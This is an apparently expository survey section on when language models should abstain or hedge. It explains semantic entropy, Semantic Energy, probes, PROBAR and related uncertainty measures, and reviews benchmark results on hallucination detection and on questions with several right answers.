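Kalai and colleagues note that besides answering or declining, a model can hedge, omit details or ask questions. They call the division into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy" because it ignores the size of an error and the degree of uncertainty. They still defend it because, unlike a split into right and wrong, it includes "I don't know".

Researchers who must classify each response as an abstention or not use different criteria. Suppose a model answers the question about Kalai's birthday with "Maybe 15 June, but I'm not sure". Under SimpleQA's rules, this answer would be incorrect because the date is wrong. The judge in *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test built around unanswerable questions, treats expressions of high uncertainty as abstentions, so it could count this reply as one. Wen and colleagues would probably call it partial abstention.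 Abstention rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

Wen and colleagues try to capture all of this in one definition. A system designer supplies three scores between 0 and 1: how answerable the query is, how confident the model is, and how well the query and response fit human values. If any score is 0, the system abstains fully. If all are 1, it answers. In every other case, the designer chooses a function that combines the scores into a degree of abstention. Nearly every real request falls in this last group, so the definition leaves the difficult part to the designer.

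Their list of ways to abstain also includes giving several perspectives without preferring one. If a user asks about an unsettled debate, that may be a good answer rather than an abstention.

Abstention can still be well defined when it comes in degrees. The model looks for the best of several replies instead of two. Kalai and colleagues propose that a model should give "the most useful response in which it is at least t confident". For example, if a model is 90% sure that Kalai's birthday is in autumn but has almost no idea of the date, its best reply at a threshold of 0.75 is "sometime in autumn". The rule doesn't require a separate category for partial answers, but somebody still has to decide which replies are more useful.

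The calibration of hedged text can also be measured. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) defines a long text as calibrated if a reader can use it to make calibrated forecasts about related questions. Suppose readers of many biographies are left 70% sure of various claims about the subjects. If the biographies are calibrated, about 70% of those claims will be true. An uninformative text could pass this test, because readers could still make calibrated forecasts from general knowledge. A grader therefore has to reward informative text as well. The paper's training objective uses proper scoring rules, which reward both calibration and informativeness.

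*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* explains how hedging can preserve correct answers that abstaining would lose. If a well-calibrated model has 60% confidence in each of a set of answers, staying silent avoids the 40% that are wrong but also withholds the 60% that are right. Hedging gives the user all of them with a warning. The paper adds that the wording should give the reason for the doubt, since "it depends on what you meant" and "I don't recall" call for different responses. The benefit of hedging depends on users taking the warning seriously. Kalai and colleagues would often prefer to withhold doubtful answers, particularly from people who ignore such warnings.

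### Costs that the model can't see

The right confidence threshold for answering depends on how much harm an error would do, which a prompt often doesn't indicate. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match the penalty for errors to the real harm, and in Nature they add that people rarely state a confidence threshold in real prompts.

A prompt can also leave unclear what the user means. In the preprint's example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model responds about mobile phones. Nobody could find the mistake by reading only the prompt and the response.

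These problems are real, but they also arise with short factual questions. Someone who asks for Kalai's birthday might want to send a card or fill in a legal form. If hidden stakes made abstention meaningless in open-ended tasks, they would also make it meaningless for this question.

A model that doesn't know the stakes can average over them. Suppose the penalty for an error is 1 point for nine users out of ten and 9 points for the tenth. The average penalty is 1.8, which gives a confidence threshold of 64%, so a model that is 80% sure should answer. This is the best single policy for the group, but it is bad for the tenth user, whose threshold is 90%. If the model asked how the answer will be used, it would protect that user and slightly delay the other nine.

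Graders of open-ended replies must also decide how heavily to penalize errors, and the WildBench rubric shows how this can go wrong. WildBench, the test based on real user chats, scores replies from 1 to 10. A reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem in a meaningful way gets 3 or 4. A fair reply with flaws such as factual errors, hallucinations or missing key information gets 5 or 6. Kalai and colleagues reason that "I don't know" may get the lower score because it gives no meaningful help. A model would then score higher by answering than by abstaining, even if it were certain that its otherwise fair reply contained a hallucination.

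Kalai and colleagues base this on the wording of the rubric, not on scores that graders gave to actual abstentions. The ranking also makes sense for some chats, since a packing list with one mistake is more useful than no list. The rubric's treatment of partial abstention is harder to defend, because it puts missing key information in the same band as hallucinations. A model that leaves out a date it doesn't know may therefore score no better than one that invents it.

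### Sentences that assert nothing

"Enjoy your visit!" can't be false, and neither can most of a poem. A sceptic can argue that a model has nothing to be unsure about when it writes such text, so "I don't know" wouldn't indicate a gap in its knowledge.

Researchers often set creative outputs aside. The preprint says that training should stop models from producing confident falsehoods, except in fiction. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* also excludes creative work.

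The sceptic is right about these sentences, since a model that responds to a request for a poem with "I don't know" has merely failed to write a poem. But few tasks consist only of such sentences. The lighthouse response combined a story with opening hours and a step count, and even its recommendation implied a false claim.

Missing knowledge can matter in creative work, too. If a parent requests a story about their son without giving his name, the model can invent one or ask for his name. Asking would be a form of abstention, justified by Wen and colleagues' first ground, an incomplete query.

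### Moving the decision to the claim

Several of these replies depend on judging claims separately. A model could estimate the chance that each claim in a draft is true, keep those above the threshold, and remove, generalise or hedge the rest. This works well for the step count and Fresnel's nationality, because both can be clearly judged true or false and the response still makes sense without them. It also avoids rejecting a whole biography for one mistake, and skips sentences that make no claim.

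Deciding separately whether to abstain on each claim doesn't guarantee that the whole text is reliable. If 50 claims are each 90% likely to be true, they all clear a threshold of 0.85, but on average five of them are false. If they are independent, the chance that all 50 are true is only 0.5%. A journalist who plans to print the whole text needs to know that chance, which the separate decisions don't provide.

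The result also depends on how the text is divided into claims. Suppose a sentence gives a tower's height and the year it was built, and the model is independently 90% sure of each. Each fact clears the 85% threshold on its own, but the sentence as a single claim is only 81% likely to be true, so it fails.

Claims also depend on each other. When Jung and Gonen asked Gemma 3 12B about the Delta Air train crash, it placed the crash in North Tarrytown, New York, and gave it a second name. Removing only the statement that the crash happened would leave a place and a name for an event the response no longer describes. Removing a claim can also make a response more misleading. If a model has low confidence in the museum's age limit and deletes it, the parent is more likely to assume that a four-year-old can climb the tower.

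A filter also removes true claims, possibly many of them. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* simulates a model that gets 25% of short factual questions wrong and whose confidence scores have an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5%, the model has to withhold 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the usual range for realistic factual questions, it still withholds about 28%. The paper doesn't simulate long text, but it cites AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.72 for biographies by GPT-4o-mini, now an old model. A filter with a similar AUROC and error target could remove about half of the true claims.

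Judging claims separately doesn't show how much each error matters, either. A wrong age limit could ruin the parent's visit, while a wrong step count hardly matters, so the two claims need different thresholds. Someone must also decide how little can be left before the model should decline the whole request. A biography without dates, employers or publications might contain no errors and still be useless to the person who asked for it.

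## Measuring uncertainty by grouping sampled answers by meaning

To decide which claims to withhold, a system needs evidence of how likely each one is to be true. One kind of evidence is whether the model gives the same answer when asked again. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday in three attempts. At least two had to be wrong, so even someone who didn't know the date could tell that the model was guessing.

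A model's uncertainty is harder to see when its answers are sentences, because it can word the same answer in many ways. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed semantic entropy, which measures how widely the answers are spread over different meanings, regardless of wording.

### From ten answers to one number

The procedure has four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
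2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that neither could be true without the other.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group.
4. Compute the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of spread.

If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the groups, then

semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The result is zero if every answer is in one group, and it rises as the answers spread over more groups.

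Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this with the capital of France. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy over the three wordings is 0.94. Grouping the two Paris answers gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33. If the second answer had been "Rome", no two answers would share a meaning, and the entropy would stay at 0.94.

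Suppose a model answers SimpleQA's question about the Dutch goalscorer ten times, in ten different wordings, and each answer has a probability of 0.1. The table compares a model that gives two names with one that gives five.

| Answers | Entropy over wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 Weghorst, 2 van Dijk | 2.30 | 0.50 |
| 4 Weghorst, 2 van Dijk, 2 Depay, 1 Gakpo, 1 Berghuis | 2.30 | 1.47 |

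For two names, the sum is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.50. For five, it is 0.37 + 0.32 + 0.32 + 0.23 + 0.23 = 1.47. The entropy over wordings is ln 10, or 2.30, in both rows, so it can't distinguish the model whose answers mostly agree from the one whose answers don't.

A semantic entropy of 0.50 doesn't mean a 50% chance of error, so it can't be compared directly with a confidence threshold. A developer first has to run the method on questions with known answers and find the entropy above which too many answers are wrong.

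The score also describes the question rather than any one answer. In the first row it is 0.50 whether the system replies "Weghorst" or "van Dijk", although four times as many samples give Weghorst. The share of samples that agree with the chosen answer is a better guide to that answer. If all ten samples are "I don't know", they form one group with an entropy of zero, so a low score doesn't show that the model has an answer.

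### Results on short questions

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT, an open model with 30 billion parameters, using about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA and CoQA. The model had to answer TriviaQA's trivia questions from memory, while CoQA's questions were about a passage it could read. With ten samples per question, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, higher than entropy over wordings on both.

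On TriviaQA, the ten samples contained an average of 1.9 distinct meanings when the model's answer was right and 3.9 when it was wrong. The number of meanings alone predicted whether an answer was right with an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA, but only 0.66 on CoQA. The team marked an answer right if it shared enough words with the reference answer, which is a crude test but reasonable for answers of a few words.

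In 2024 Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal presented semantic entropy in *Nature* as a way to detect hallucinations, and researchers now routinely compare new methods with it. It has scored lower on newer models. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.79 on TriviaQA for four open models from the Llama and Qwen families. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured 0.70 for Qwen3-8B and 0.75 for Baidu's ERNIE-21B-A3B. These studies also used different settings from the 2024 paper, so the newer models may not be the only reason for the drop.

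### Settings that change the score

The first setting is the number of samples. If a model gives a different answer one time in ten, five samples will all miss it 59% of the time (0.9⁵), ten will all miss it 35% of the time, and twenty 12%. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than twenty samples were often sufficient. Li's team used five.

Temperature controls how often the model picks less likely words. If it is too low, the samples repeat each other and miss alternatives, and if it is too high, the answers are more varied but less accurate. Kuhn and colleagues, using OPT, got the best AUROC on TriviaQA at 0.5. Li and colleagues sampled at 1.0, as did Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*. The two studies that used 1.0 may therefore understate how well the method works with a tuned temperature, although the best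 temperature for OPT may not be best for other models.

A separate, smaller language model is used to group the answers by labeling each pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Its input includes the question, because "Paris." on its own isn't a statement about France. When Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 answers by hand, the model had correctly classified whether answers meant the same thing 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. To save time, their program compares a new answer with only one member of each existing group. If the model's labels match A with B and B with C, but not A with C, the groups depend on the order of comparison.

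The formula for the entropy also varies between papers. Kuhn and colleagues estimate it by averaging −ln p over the groups, which gives a rare meaning as much weight as a common one. For groups with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, this gives 1.20, compared with 0.33 from the formula above. Agnimo and colleagues rescale the group probabilities to add up to 1 and then use the formula above. A cut-off chosen for one version therefore doesn't work for the other.

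The hardest choice is what counts as the same meaning. "Wout Weghorst, a striker" entails "Wout Weghorst", but not the reverse, so a test that requires entailment in both directions puts them in different groups. It also separates "12 October" from "sometime in autumn", though both could be true. Long answers often differ in such details, which is why the model in Wang and Holmes's example looked uncertain when it gave different supporting facts for the same answer. Kuhn and colleagues expected that summaries would need better ways to recognise paraphrases. A high uncertainty score can also mean that a question has several right answers.

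### When every sample is wrong

If all the samples mean the same thing, they form one group with a probability of 1, and the entropy is zero whether the shared answer is right or wrong. Ma and colleagues report that in some datasets, the answer was wrong for nearly half of the questions whose samples formed a single group. Taking more samples doesn't help if the model always makes the same mistake.

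TruthfulQA tests this weakness well because its 817 questions invite common misconceptions. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, found that semantic entropy's AUROC on it was 0.58 for Qwen2-7B and between 0.55 and 0.60 for all four models compared. They explain that a model that firmly believes a misconception will express it consistently, so a measure based on its outputs reflects the belief, not whether it is true.

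They also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The probes scored between 0.80 and 0.94 on the same four models. This comparison favours the probes, because the researchers trained and tested them on supplied right and wrong answers to each question instead of on text the model wrote. Semantic entropy gives one score per question, so it could not separate two answers to the same question.

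Li and colleagues found much the same weakness using the models' own answers to TruthfulQA. Semantic entropy scored 0.54 to 0.60 on their four models, while SAPLMA, a probe trained on labelled answers, scored 0.75 to 0.86. The models' activations therefore seem to contain information that repeated sampling misses, but using it requires access to the model's internals and labelled examples, preferably from several kinds of question. When Cho and colleagues trained a probe only on TruthfulQA and tested it on three other question sets, its average AUROC ranged from 0.39 to 0.66 depending on the model.

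Ma and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no labelled answers. Before a model picks a word fragment, it gives every candidate a raw score called a logit, then converts the logits into probabilities. The conversion keeps only the differences between logits and discards their overall size. With two candidates, logits of 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do logits of 12 and 10. They argue that the overall size matters because logits tend to be larger for material that resembles the training data.

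Their measure, Semantic Energy, groups the samples as before but scores each group by its logits:

energy of a group = −(1/n) × the sum of the average logits of its answers,

where n is the total number of samples. Lower energy means more confidence. This lets the method distinguish between two questions on which all the samples agree.

When all the sampled answers to a question fell into one group, Semantic Energy had an AUROC of 0.62 and 0.67 on two question sets with Qwen3-8B, and 0.59 and 0.66 with ERNIE. Semantic entropy scores exactly 0.5 on these questions because it gives them all the same value. Over all questions, Semantic Energy improved the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06, but a system relying on it would still miss many confident errors. It also needs the logits, which companies with closed models generally don't provide.

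Semantic entropy misses ignorance that produces the same wrong answer every time. It would have picked up DeepSeek-V3's scattered guesses, though, which also came from missing knowledge, so Ma and colleagues go too far when they say it captures only aleatoric uncertainty.

### Beyond short questions

Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 uncertainty estimators on four tasks. Three come from HalluLens: answering short questions about Wikipedia articles, writing long factual text, and rejecting questions about things that don't exist. The fourth, RAGTruth, contains summaries, answers and descriptions based on supplied material, in which human annotators marked unsupported passages. The study covers only Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2, all now old, because no other models with these human labels were small and open enough for the full comparison.

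The table gives the average AUROC across the three models for six of the scores. A value below 0.5 means the errors tended to look more certain than the good responses.

| Score | Short answers | Long text | Rejecting invented things | Faithfulness to a source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Number of meanings | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Average agreement between samples (LUQ) | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
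| Probability of the response | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Length of the response | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

Semantic entropy was useful for short answers, but counting the distinct meanings among the sampled answers worked better, the opposite of what Kuhn and colleagues had found. On two of the other tasks, response length was a much better warning sign than semantic entropy.

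Claim-conditioned probability needs only one response. At each word fragment, it takes the ten most likely alternatives and measures how much of their probability goes to ones that preserve the meaning rather than contradict it. Its AUROC was above 0.6 on all four tasks, though its average combines very different results across models.

The faithfulness result of 0.42 is worse than guessing, and the way semantic entropy weights samples may explain it. Two responses that are each 200 tokens (word fragments) long are unlikely to entail each other, so almost every sample forms its own group. The formula then compares the probabilities of whole responses. If the tokens of one response are on average 5% more probable than those of another, the whole response is about 17,000 times more probable (1.05²⁰⁰). One sample can therefore get nearly all the weight and push the entropy towards zero, even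 if all ten samples disagree.

Longer responses make this more likely, and in RAGTruth they also contain more hallucinations. For Llama 2 13B, the share of responses with a hallucination rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. Agnimo and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits their results. Giving every sample equal weight wouldn't solve the problem, because ten samples in ten separate groups would then always score 2.30. Applying the method to single claims instead of whole responses avoids much of the problem.

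Checking for contradictions can also work better than requiring entailment when responses are long. Agnimo and colleagues tested both versions of DegMat, a measure that averages the agreement between all pairs of samples. On long text, the contradiction version scored 0.65 and the entailment version 0.57. On short answers, the contradiction version scored lower, at 0.69 compared with 0.75. Two long texts don't contradict each other just because they mention different facts, but two different short answers usually do.

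The quality measure for the long-text results rewards quantity as well as accuracy. It combines the share of claims that Wikipedia supports with the number of supported claims, up to a target of 32, and treats a score below 0.5 as an error. A response with ten claims, all of them supported, scores 0.48 and counts as an error. A model that left out everything it was unsure of could therefore fail, so this test does not reliably show whether an estimator helps with partial abstention.

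OpenHalDet is a broader test with newer models. Li and colleagues tested 16 detection methods on 17 datasets, including ones for summarization, mathematics, code and tool use. They ran the full set on four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini labelled each response as correct, a hallucination or an abstention, and they left abstentions out of the scores. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the four models.

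| Method | Average over all datasets | Summaries of news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.58–0.62 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Perplexity | 0.65–0.73 | 0.54–0.64 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.72 | 0.59–0.64 |
| SAPLMA (trained probe) | 0.73–0.78 | 0.57–0.67 |

Perplexity measures how improbable a response's words are under the model, and it needs only that response. It beat semantic entropy on average for all four models, with a fraction of the computation needed to sample five more answers. SAPLMA did better still, but it had the advantage of being trained on labelled examples from each dataset. No method scored above 0.70 on the news summaries.

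These figures may still overstate how well the scores would work in practice. Many of the AUROCs in Li and colleagues' tables are close to 0.5, but none is below it. With so many weak scores, some should have fallen below 0.5 by chance, which suggests that the researchers reversed those that did. A developer can do the same only with labelled examples that show which scores to reverse.

Labelled examples from the actual task are also the best way to choose an estimator. When Agnimo and colleagues kept the model the same and changed the task, the estimators' rankings were almost unrelated, with an average rank correlation between 0.09 and 0.13 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation). An estimator that works well on trivia may therefore be a poor choice for deciding what to leave out of a summary.

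## Questions with several right answers

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025, revised January 2026) uses two types of diabetes to show what goes wrong when researchers treat varied answers as a sign of ignorance. People with type 1 diabetes lack one hormone, insulin, so if a model names three different hormones in three attempts, at least two of its answers are wrong. But type 2 diabetes can be treated with metformin, a sulfonylurea, a DPP-4 inhibitor or one of several other drugs, so a model that names three different drugs may be right each time.

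Semantic entropy, the spread of sampled answers over different meanings, can be as high for a question with several right answers as for one the model can't answer. The share of samples that agree with the chosen answer has the same weakness. A model that splits its answers evenly between three right ones gives each only a third of the time. A system that treated this share as the chance of being right, and answered only above a 50% threshold, would say "I don't know" to a question the model never gets wrong.

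### Dividing uncertainty into two parts

Tomov and colleagues compare two distributions over the possible answers, after grouping answers that mean the same. The model's distribution, p, is how often it gives each answer. The true distribution, p*, divides the probability among the right answers. Then

total uncertainty = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p).

H(p*) is the entropy of the true distribution and represents aleatoric uncertainty. It is zero when only one answer is right. KL(p* ‖ p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one and represents epistemic uncertainty. It is the sum of p* ln(p*/p) over the right answers.

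One of their test questions asks for a component of the fire triangle, the three things a fire needs: heat, fuel and oxygen. Suppose a model gives each answer a third of the time, so its semantic entropy is ln 3, or about 1.10. If the true distribution is also uniform, the ratio of true to model probability, p*/p, is 1 for every answer. Since ln 1 is 0, the model has no epistemic error, and all of the 1.10 is aleatoric.

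Now suppose a model splits its answers evenly among three candidates, but only one is right. The right answer has p* = 1 and p = 1/3, so the epistemic error is ln 3, which is all of the 1.10. The semantic entropy is the same as before, although this model is wrong two thirds of the time.

### Why spread is informative when one answer is right

When a question has one right answer, the epistemic error is the negative natural log of the probability that the model gives that answer. Tomov and colleagues prove two bounds that explain why semantic entropy works on these questions.

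A wide spread guarantees some error. If there are two candidate answers and the entropy is at least 0.50, neither answer can have a probability above about 80%. That includes the right one, so the error is at least −ln 0.8, or 0.22. A wider spread raises this minimum.

A narrow spread makes a large error unlikely but can't rule it out. When a model gives one answer at least 90% of the time, its error is at most 0.11 if that answer is right and at least 2.30 if it is wrong. The model's average error over all questions limits how often it can be confidently wrong. If the average is 0.2 and the model is this confident on 80% of questions, errors of 2.30 or more can affect at most 8.7% of all questions (0.2/2.30), and therefore at most 11% of the confident answers (8.7/80).

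This guarantee is weak for questions that the model usually gets wrong, as it may on TruthfulQA, because the average error is then high.

### Why the model's answers can't separate the two parts

When several answers may be right, neither bound holds. Tomov and colleagues prove that no score calculated from p alone can recover the epistemic part. For any distribution p over K possible answers, the epistemic error is zero if the truth matches p. If instead the only right answer is the one the model gives least often, that answer has probability at most 1/K, so the error is at least ln K. The score is the same in both cases because p is the same. More samples don't help, since they only make the estimate of p more precise.

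Comparing several models has a similar problem. Suppose one model always answers "heat", another always "fuel" and a third always "oxygen". They disagree as much as three models can, which the usual formula treats as epistemic uncertainty. But their average is an even split between the three answers, which is exactly right if the true distribution is also even.

The proof assumes that nothing is known about the truth. Tomov and colleagues point out that anyone who knew that all the candidates were equally right could calculate the epistemic error exactly, and a narrow spread would become the warning sign. The obstacle is therefore ignorance of how many answers are right. The proof also does not rule out methods that use more than p, such as the model's internal activations or a separate check of each answer.

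### Testing the scores on real questions

To test this, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with several right answers and an estimate of p* for each, so they adapted two existing datasets. MAQA, by Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024), contains 2,042 questions that each require several answers, such as who judged the first season of *Britain's Got Talent*. AmbigQA uses questions that people typed into Google and reviewers found ambiguous. Tomov's team reworded the questions to ask for one answer.

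They estimated p* by counting how many passages in English Wikipedia support each answer. They searched 65 million passages for ones containing both a keyword from the question and a candidate answer. A language model then checked that each passage stated the fact, because a passage containing "Apple" and "Steve Jobs" might describe him as chief executive rather than founder. The counts for the fire triangle were nearly even, with 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen. For a princess in *Frozen*, they counted 188 for Elsa and 91 for Anna. They dropped questions for which any answer had no passages, leaving 468 from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA.

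They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B. Their measure, which works like AUROC, is the probability that, of two questions, the one with the higher uncertainty score also has the larger epistemic error, so random guessing scores 0.5. The table gives the range across the six models for four of the seven methods.

| Method | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
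|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Neural-network probe of activations | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Disagreement between three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Across the seven methods, scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.91 on TriviaQA, which is treated as having one right answer per question, and from 0.49 to 0.67 on the other two datasets. On the questions whose correct answers were most evenly spread, many of the scores went in the wrong direction.

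The problem grew worse as models improved. Between the 1-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, semantic entropy's score rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA. Tomov and colleagues suggest that the small model had often learned none of the answers and produced scattered guesses, so varied answers were still a sign of ignorance.

### Whether word frequency is a fair standard

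Tomov and colleagues argue that the reference distribution should come from counting passages in a model's training text, because an ideal model with unlimited data would reproduce the frequencies in that text. Companies don't publish their training data, so the counts come from Wikipedia instead. Counting in two other large text collections gave similar results. Tomov and colleagues concede that nobody has shown that real models approach this distribution as their data grows.

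However, a count of passages measures how often people write about an answer, not how correct it is. Elsa and Anna are equally correct as examples of a princess, even if more passages mention one of them. Similarly, metformin's share of Wikipedia passages is not the chance that a particular patient should take it.

The definition of error matters even more than the counts. The table compares three imaginary models on a question like the one about the fire triangle.

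| Model's answers | Right answers | Epistemic error | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split over three | All three, equally | 0 | 100% |
| "Oxygen" 98% of the time, the others 1% each | All three, equally | 1.98 | 100% |
| Even split over three | Only one | 1.10 | 33% |

The model that nearly always says "oxygen" is never wrong, but it has a higher epistemic error than the model that is wrong two thirds of the time. This matters in practice because Tomov and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models nearly always gave the same answer to most of these questions, and so had larger epistemic errors than the base models. Someone who asked for one component would not care about this error. The experiment shows that spread is a poor guide to whether a model's answers match the frequencies in Wikipedia, but not that it is equally poor at predicting wrong answers.

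*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tests the more practical question by accepting any right answer. It uses 539 questions, each in several versions. One version has a single right answer, while another asks for any one of several, such as one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. Scores run from 0, for rejecting answers at random, to 1, for rejecting the wrong ones first. When several answers were right, the average score across five models fell from 0.59 to 0.43 for semantic entropy and from 0.61 to 0.26 for the model's stated confidence. Having several right answers lowers these scores considerably, but most of them remain far better than chance.

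Simulation can provide a true distribution without counting passages. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses programs that, for example, generate imaginary companies and decide whether each one defaults on its debts. A model reads a memo that leaves out some of the deciding facts, and the researchers can calculate the exact chance of default given the memo, which is 12.3% for one company. This removes the doubt about p*, but each company either defaults or doesn't, so the question has an uncertain outcome rather than several right answers. To simulate the fire-triangle question, someone would still have to decide how right each component is.

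### Checking whether each answer is acceptable

If any right answer will do, a natural solution is to check the answers themselves instead of whether they agree. Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, do this with a measure called PROBAR, the probability that the model assigns to adequate responses. They sample several answers, have a judge label each one as adequate or not, and calculate

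PROBAR = number of adequate answers / number of sampled answers.

If ten samples for the fire triangle contain four "heat", three "fuel" and three "oxygen", the semantic entropy is 1.09, close to its maximum for three answers, but PROBAR is 1. If a model gives the same nonsensical answer ten times, both semantic entropy and PROBAR are zero. PROBAR also estimates p in the threshold rule, so if the judge is accurate, a system can compare it directly with a confidence threshold.

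Ilia and Aziz tested PROBAR on four sizes of OPT, an old family of open models. The tasks were answering questions about a passage, answering 1,070 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA and predicting the next word of a text. PROBAR generally predicted errors better than semantic entropy did, except with the 13-billion-parameter model on AmbigQA, where the two performed about equally. Ilia and Aziz found that the samples on AmbigQA differed mostly in wording, so PROBAR had little real variety to handle.

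On 50 passage questions with hand-labelled answers, PROBAR with an automatic judge did better than semantic entropy with human grouping. Better software for recognising paraphrases would therefore not have closed the gap.

The judge is the method's weak point. When a question is about a passage, the judge can read that passage, but on AmbigQA it had to rely on what it had learned in training, and Ilia and Aziz didn't measure how accurate it was there. Their judge was also a newer model than OPT, so some of the improvement may come from its greater factual knowledge. If the judge makes the same factual error as the model, it will approve the false answer. Ilia and Aziz also tested only short answers, whereas longer ones can be partly adequate.

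A system doesn't always need to abstain when PROBAR is low. If three out of ten samples are adequate and the judge can reliably identify them, the system can give one of those three. Ilia and Aziz report initial experiments with this approach.

### Asking for all the answers

Another remedy is to change the request so that it asks for all the right answers at once. A request for all the components of the fire triangle has only one complete answer, so a model that knows the components should give the same list each time. This removes most of the aleatoric uncertainty without a new formula.

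In the original version of MAQA, Yang and colleagues asked models for complete lists of answers. They sampled five responses per question and measured how well the responses agreed. On questions about world knowledge, agreement predicted correctness with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.81 on questions with one answer. The AUROC dropped more for scores based on token probabilities. For example, it fell from 0.75 to 0.68 for the entropy at the first token of each answer.

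Tomov and colleagues found near-random scores on questions from the same dataset, but they used a different task, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Tomov's team asked for one component and compared the model's choices with Wikipedia frequencies, while Yang's team asked for all the components and counted how many of the listed items were right.

That measure doesn't penalize omissions. A response that lists only "heat" gets full marks, so the main results don't show whether agreement can detect an incomplete list. Omissions are a bigger risk for long lists, such as the members of the Commonwealth. Yang and colleagues also found that on mathematics and commonsense questions, the models' token probabilities rose after the first item, so later items can look more reliable than they are.

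### Suggesting an answer and asking again

In 2024 Yadkori and colleagues proposed iterative prompting, which puts an answer into the prompt and asks the question again. If the prompt suggests "carbon" as a component of the fire triangle, a model that has learned the components should still answer "heat", "fuel" or "oxygen", while one that hasn't is more likely to repeat "carbon". The method measures how much each answer depends on the ones already in the prompt. If there is no dependence, the score is zero, even if the model gives many different answers.

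The impossibility proof doesn't rule out this method, because the method uses the model's reactions to altered prompts as well as its original distribution. But it hasn't worked well in practice. Tomov and colleagues measured scores of 0.53 to 0.60 on MAQA and 0.56 to 0.66 on AmbigQA, about the same as semantic entropy. They also object that the method makes unrealistic assumptions about how models behave, citing research on prompts that conflict with what a model has learned.

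Their measure of error could partly explain why iterative prompting failed, but the method also failed when researchers checked only whether answers were right. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) tested it on AmbigQA with Qwen3-14B in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*. On a scale where 0 is random rejection and 1 is perfect, iterative prompting scored 0.01 and semantic entropy scored 0.42.

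### Separating the meanings of a question

A question can have several right answers because its meaning is unclear. The answer to "Where does the new Fallout game take place?" depends on which game the user means, and it is Appalachia if they mean *Fallout 76*. Once the user names the game, only one answer is left. A clear question can also have several right answers. If a user asks for one component of the fire triangle, heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct. A system can remove only the first kind of uncertainty by asking the user what they mean.

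Whether a question has several right answers or is only unclear depends on how much context is available. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) makes the same point about aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in general, since extra information can turn one into the other. A doctor who knows about the patient's kidneys and other conditions can narrow down the choice of drug for type 2 diabetes, an example Tomov and colleagues present as irreducible uncertainty. Their experiment also mixes the two kinds of question. Most of its questions came from AmbigQA, where questions often have several answers because they are unclear. Tomov and colleagues know of only one dataset, MAQA, whose questions would still have several answers if they were worded more precisely.

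*Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (Cole, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) had Google's PaLM model restate an ambiguous question more clearly and then answer it. The paper measured confidence by how many of ten samples matched the model's main answer. On AmbigQA, this measure had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.73 for the probability of the text. On clear questions the two were nearly equal, at 0.83 and 0.84. These figures are much higher than those from Tomov and colleagues, probably in part because Cole's team accepted a correct answer to any reasonable interpretation.

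Cole and colleagues were much less successful at predicting which questions were ambiguous. Their best method was right 58% of the time, while always guessing "ambiguous" would have been right 53%. They suggest that nearly every question is somewhat ambiguous. For example, someone who asks where the World Cup will be usually wants to know the country, but a fan who lives there may want the cities.

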